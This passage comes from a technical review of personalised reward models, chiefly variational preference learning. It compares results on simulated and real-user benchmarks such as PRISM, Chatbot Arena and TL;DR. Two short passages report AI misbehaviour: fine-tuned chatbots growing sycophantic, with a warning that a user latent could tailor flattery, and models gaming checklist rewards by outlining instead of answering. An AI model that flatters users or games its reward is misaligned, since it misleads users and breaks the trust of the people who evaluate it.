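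The probes suggest that the latent encodes topic, and colouring the plot by topic confirms that one cluster is cooking and the other programming. The team tests this further by changing the encoder's input in two ways. Reversing every choice in the contexts moves 1% of users to the other cluster. Replacing the context pairs with pairs on the other topic, while keeping each user's taste the same, moves 96%.

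To fix this model, the team gives new users the same survey of 16 pairs, chosen so that the two answers often differ mainly in length, and retrains the encoder and decoder on their choices. More active units or a sharper plot would not fix it. The team then repeats the exchange test on disputed pairs before drawing another plot.

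## What data from real users show

VPL's largest gains, including the 25 points on UltraFeedback-P, came from simulated users. It has usually predicted real people's choices less accurately than a reward model that ignores who is choosing. But in most of those comparisons VPL had far less training data, so the scores are weaker evidence against latent variables than they appear.

### What simulated users leave out

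Each simulated user in UltraFeedback-P applies one criterion, using scores that GPT-4 assigned. There are only two or four types of user, so an encoder that sorts contexts by type has learned everything about the users.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight personalisation methods on three datasets, only one of which has human annotators. That dataset, TL;DR, contains summaries of Reddit posts, and the study used the five annotators who had labelled the most pairs. The users in P-SOUPS are defined by opposing instructions about expertise, informativeness and style, and each user in Personal-LLM is an existing reward model.

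| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least one user disagrees | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

The real annotators disagree with each other less often than the simulated users do, which leaves less for a latent variable to explain. Each annotator is probably also less consistent than a simulated user, which makes the same choice every time it sees the same pair. Dong and colleagues list the consistency of the TL;DR annotators as unknown but suggest, by analogy with survey research, that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%.

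Inconsistency limits how accurate any reward model can be. If a person picks their favoured answer with probability p, independently each time, they repeat their choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Let c be the average repeat rate over many pairs. The best accuracy A that any model could reach for this person then satisfies

$$c \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

The accuracy A is at its lower limit if every pair is either an easy choice or a coin toss, and at its upper limit if all pairs are equally hard. A repeat rate of 90% therefore allows an accuracy of 90% to 95%. Since the TL;DR majority agrees with each annotator on 81% to 87% of pairs, perfect personalisation could add between 3 and 14 points to a perfect user-blind model. At a repeat rate of 75%, accuracy could not exceed 85%, and personalisation might add nothing.

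A person may also have no settled preference to infer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on psychological research holding that people form a preference on an unfamiliar question while they answer it. If so, the pairs a new user labels at sign-up may record first reactions that the user would revise after some thought.

More elaborate simulations also have problems. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset. They also had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same overall order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, talked about different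 topics, and were influenced more by an answer's position on the screen. Such simulations may be good enough to compare chatbots on average, but a user latent has to capture individual preferences.

### VPL on real choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of real users' choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Its designers kept users with at least five labelled pairs, had GPT-4o-mini select questions on which tastes might differ, and then kept the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed most. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. The designers set aside about half of the PRISM users and two thirds of the Chatbot Arena users for testing.

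In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later ran VPL on the same benchmark with a larger base model as well. The table gives accuracy from both studies.

| Study | Data | Base model | User-blind reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe | Chatbot Arena | Llama 3B | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe | Chatbot Arena | Llama 8B | 68.3% | 54.9% |
| SynthesizeMe | PRISM | Llama 3B | 61.7% | 58.3% |
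| SynthesizeMe | PRISM | Llama 8B | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena | Llama 8B | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena | Llama 70B | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | Llama 8B | 63.3% | 58.3% |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | Llama 70B | 63.4% | 59.7% |

VPL loses every comparison, but in both studies the user-blind model learned from the unfiltered data. In the SynthesizeMe study, that was about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. If VPL was limited to the benchmark's own training users, as the study implies, then at the average number of pairs per user it had about 235 pairs from 23 Chatbot Arena users and about 6,500 from 280 PRISM users. The user-blind model would then have had roughly a hundred times as much data on Chatbot Arena and seven times as much on PRISM. This fits the scores across the two studies, where VPL trails by 9 to 13 points on Chatbot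 Arena and by 3 to 6 on PRISM.

A user-blind model trained on the same pairs as VPL would show how much of the deficit comes from the latent. Whatever that comparison showed, the practical result for developers would still hold, because a user-blind model can learn from the plentiful choices of people who each labelled one or two pairs, while VPL needs several choices from the same person.

PersonalRewardBench also shows that results from simulated users can be badly misleading. Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt to new simulated users on Personal-LLM. One method, Group Preference Optimization, uses a small transformer to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. With 30 to 300 pairs per new user, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on each user's full data. On PersonalRewardBench, the same method scored 54% to 59%. The real users there had supplied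 fewer pairs, which explains some of the drop, but even a few dozen pairs is more than most people will label.

### Separate models and pooled training

With enough data per person, a developer could train a separate reward model for each user. Dong and colleagues found that this simple approach was the second most accurate on average. The best method, which combined a learned vector for each user with shared training, improved on it by up to 6%. On Personal-LLM, both were well ahead of the other methods, including VPL. Where the simulated users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%.

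On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, almost every method did about equally well. Only the method that retrieved a user's earlier choices and put them in a language model's prompt did worse. Personalisation probably gained so little there because disagreement between annotators was limited.

Personalising can also damage a reward model's general abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well, each on one user's choices. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets but barely changed on TL;DR. Fine-tuning changes the whole network for one person, whereas VPL shares one network among all users, so VPL's scores could fall by less or more.

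Kirk and colleagues asked real people to judge the finished chatbots, which none of the accuracy studies did. Each participant talked to four of them without knowing which was which:

- an off-the-shelf version of Llama,
- a version fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together,
- a version that also had a learned vector for that participant,
- a version whose prompt described the participant.

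The learned vector is a weighted mix of components that all users share, and training fits the weights to each known user. It serves a similar purpose to a variational latent but isn't one, because it has no encoder or prior. People preferred both fine-tuned versions to the other two, but the personal vector made only a marginal difference between the fine-tuned versions.

The pooled version may have done some personalising. Kirk and colleagues point out that different people ask different kinds of questions, so a model can adapt to the question without data on who asked it. The ratings used to build the personal vectors were also two years old by then, and some participants' tastes had probably changed.

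User satisfaction doesn't prove success either. Both fine-tuned chatbots were wordier and more sycophantic than the original, and did more to build a relationship with the user. People rated this behavior highly in a short session, but it may not be good for them in the long run. A latent that predicted such ratings perfectly would help a policy tailor its flattery to each person.

### Personalized RewardBench

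Real users' choices reflect both personal taste and the general quality of the answers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each asker had also written a longer account of what they needed, and *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025) describes how to extract from such an account a list of points that a good answer should cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5. The ranges below cover the averages for three subject areas.

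| Rating | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Coverage of the asker's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The separation is good but incomplete. The rejected answers are about 0.3 to 0.7 points worse on every general measure, although Ma and colleagues write that the answers differ only in how well they suit the person. Preferred and rejected answers also differ somewhat in style. Classifiers that received only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or statistics such as sentence length, distinguished them with 61% to 65% accuracy.

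The best of 17 existing reward models and AI judges, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three areas. The models received only the question and the answers, so they had no information about the user with which to personalise. The scores therefore measure how well general good sense predicts what a particular asker wanted, although Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation. When Gemini-3-Flash also received the asker's points, it scored 98% to 99%, but it had written the answers from those same points.

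The benchmark has only one question per user, so VPL's encoder had no earlier choices by that user. Ma and colleagues instead put a written description of the user in the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, VPL averaged 66.6% over the three areas, against 61.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, VPL averaged 56.3% and the ordinary reward model 68.5%. All of these models were trained on Chatbot Arena choices. Changing the base model therefore mattered more than adding a latent variable, and neither result tests whether VPL can infer a user's taste from their choices.

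Ma and colleagues also report that scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model works in practice. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the policies trained on them with PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, higher than for two older benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Describing the user in words

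A system can also represent a person in plain text, such as "prefers short answers and dislikes hedging". The person can read and correct this description, which isn't possible with 1,024 numbers. Text can also express conditions. Zhang and colleagues' model, P-GenRM, writes a new description for each question. For one PRISM user, it gave openness to philosophical discussion a 15% weight when the question was about moral responsibility, and left it out when the user asked for music.

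SynthesizeMe builds its descriptions, called personas, from a user's choices. A language model generates possible explanations for why the user preferred one answer to another, and the program discards those that lead to wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it held back. The language model then writes a persona from that set, and the program selects a few of the user's past choices to include as examples.

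When users have so few choices, a persona selected as the best of ten attempts can pass the check by chance, without being true of the user. If the program holds back three choices, a random guesser gets all three right one time in eight. If the attempts were independent, at least one of ten random guessers would get all three right 74% of the time.

The SynthesizeMe study tested personas and examples separately to see what the persona contributes. A language model that had not been fine-tuned on preference data judged the answers.

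| Data and model | No user information | Persona only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 8B | 53.7% | 57.4% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, 70B | 56.7% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| PRISM, 8B | 52.8% | 53.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
| PRISM, 70B | 54.4% | 53.8% | 57.8% | 57.0% |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, all of the gain came from the examples. Adding the persona to them did not change accuracy on Chatbot Arena and slightly lowered it on PRISM. The margins of error are about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one on PRISM, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, a user who corrected the persona in such a system might find that the rewards hardly changed.

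P-GenRM provides stronger evidence for describing users in text. It trains a language model to describe the user, turn that description into weighted criteria, and then score the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, 5.5 and 2 points above the user-blind reward. Averaging over many descriptions, some of them for similar users, raised these results to 75.9% and 68.1%.

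Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues indicate that P-GenRM uses information about the person. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past choice per user to 72.7% with three. When it used only the descriptions and choices of eight similar users, much like an exchange of latents, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. But this replaced both the user's description and their past choices, so it doesn't show which of them the scores depend on. A direct test would reverse one statement in the description, keep the past choices the same, and check whether the preferred answer changes on the pairs where that statement matters.

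Other attempts to use text have helped less. Ma and colleagues found that putting a user's raw history into a reward model's prompt made the model less accurate. Training a second model to turn the history into a list of likely requirements restored the reward model's accuracy, and often raised it above what it was with no history. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people liked the chatbot that was given a description of them less than either fine-tuned chatbot. Adding a summary of their past preferences to a description that contained only demographic facts made little difference.

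Even people's own statements about what they want from an AI improve predictions of their choices only a little. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model predict PRISM users' choices from various facts about them. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the user, 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave, and 64.0% with a persona inferred from the user's choices. Either people's statements are a poor guide to what they choose, or the model applied them poorly.

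Models can also game readable criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores answers against yes/no requirements drawn from the instruction, such as whether a text contains three commas. In early experiments, models trained on these scores sometimes outlined the answer instead of writing it. A model could game a list of one user's wishes in the same way, though the paper's checklists were not personal.

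### Checking with the people concerned

Both studies on PersonalRewardBench tested VPL on people who were not in its training data, but such tests need more people. With 89 test users from Chatbot Arena, the margin of error on VPL's accuracy was almost six points.

None of these studies asked people to label the same pairs again after a few weeks. Kirk and colleagues did return to their participants after two years, but for new conversations. A team could run a retest cheaply by repeating some pairs within the first session and again a month later. If people repeat 85% of their choices within a session and 75% after a month, the 15% that differ within the session measure noise, and the further ten-point drop measures change. The team could also infer a latent from each session and check whether two latents from the same person predict more similar choices than latents from two different people.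 If they don't, the system has not found a lasting taste.

The SynthesizeMe study compared inferred personas with what users had said they wanted, which comes close to asking users whether the inferred preferences are theirs. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its user's statement. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter model matched 56% of the time. When the researchers paired these personas with random users' statements, they still matched 46% to 47% of the time, which means that much of their content would fit almost anyone.

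Blair and colleagues asked 30 participants to comment on the behaviour of a simulated agent, such as whether it was respectful to others while picking apples. They then used a language model to guess which features the participants were judging by, suggest some they might have overlooked, and prompt them to respond. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios. A model given the whole dialogue predicted these labels 9% to 12% more accurately than one built without the reflective questions. This may be because participants thought their views through, or simply because they gave the model more information. Either would be useful. Kirk and colleagues' survey also reports that people view systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than those that infer them silently.

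Nobody has yet checked with real users whether a latent like VPL's fits them. One test would show each person two descriptions, one produced from their own latent and one from a stranger's, and ask which fits better. If the latent contains nothing personal, people will choose their own about half the time. Showing people only their own description and asking if they agree would not be enough, because a vague description will suit most people. The test also works without descriptions if the system picks the answers it ranks highest under each latent and the user says which set they prefer.

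**Error by group size.** Dong and colleagues reported results for each user of Personal-LLM, including a simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The user-blind model failed this user, a separate model worked well, and the method with the best average worked only partly. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM data, which comes from real people, into groups of 18 to 930 examples and measured P-GenRM's accuracy in each. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, and the average over groups was almost the same as the average over examples, so small groups did no worse overall.

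However, those groups were based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of the users. If a description got someone's taste wrong, that person would be put in the wrong group, and the breakdown would not show the error. The groups should be based on something the model did not produce, such as survey answers or choices on pairs that everyone labelled. No one has published a breakdown of this kind for VPL on real users.

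If such a breakdown showed a badly served group, a team could give its members more weight in training. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, do this automatically for the users whose choices their model predicts worst. But users can be hard to predict because their tastes are rare or because they choose carelessly, and extra weight helps only those with rare tastes. A team could tell the two apart by repeating a few questions.
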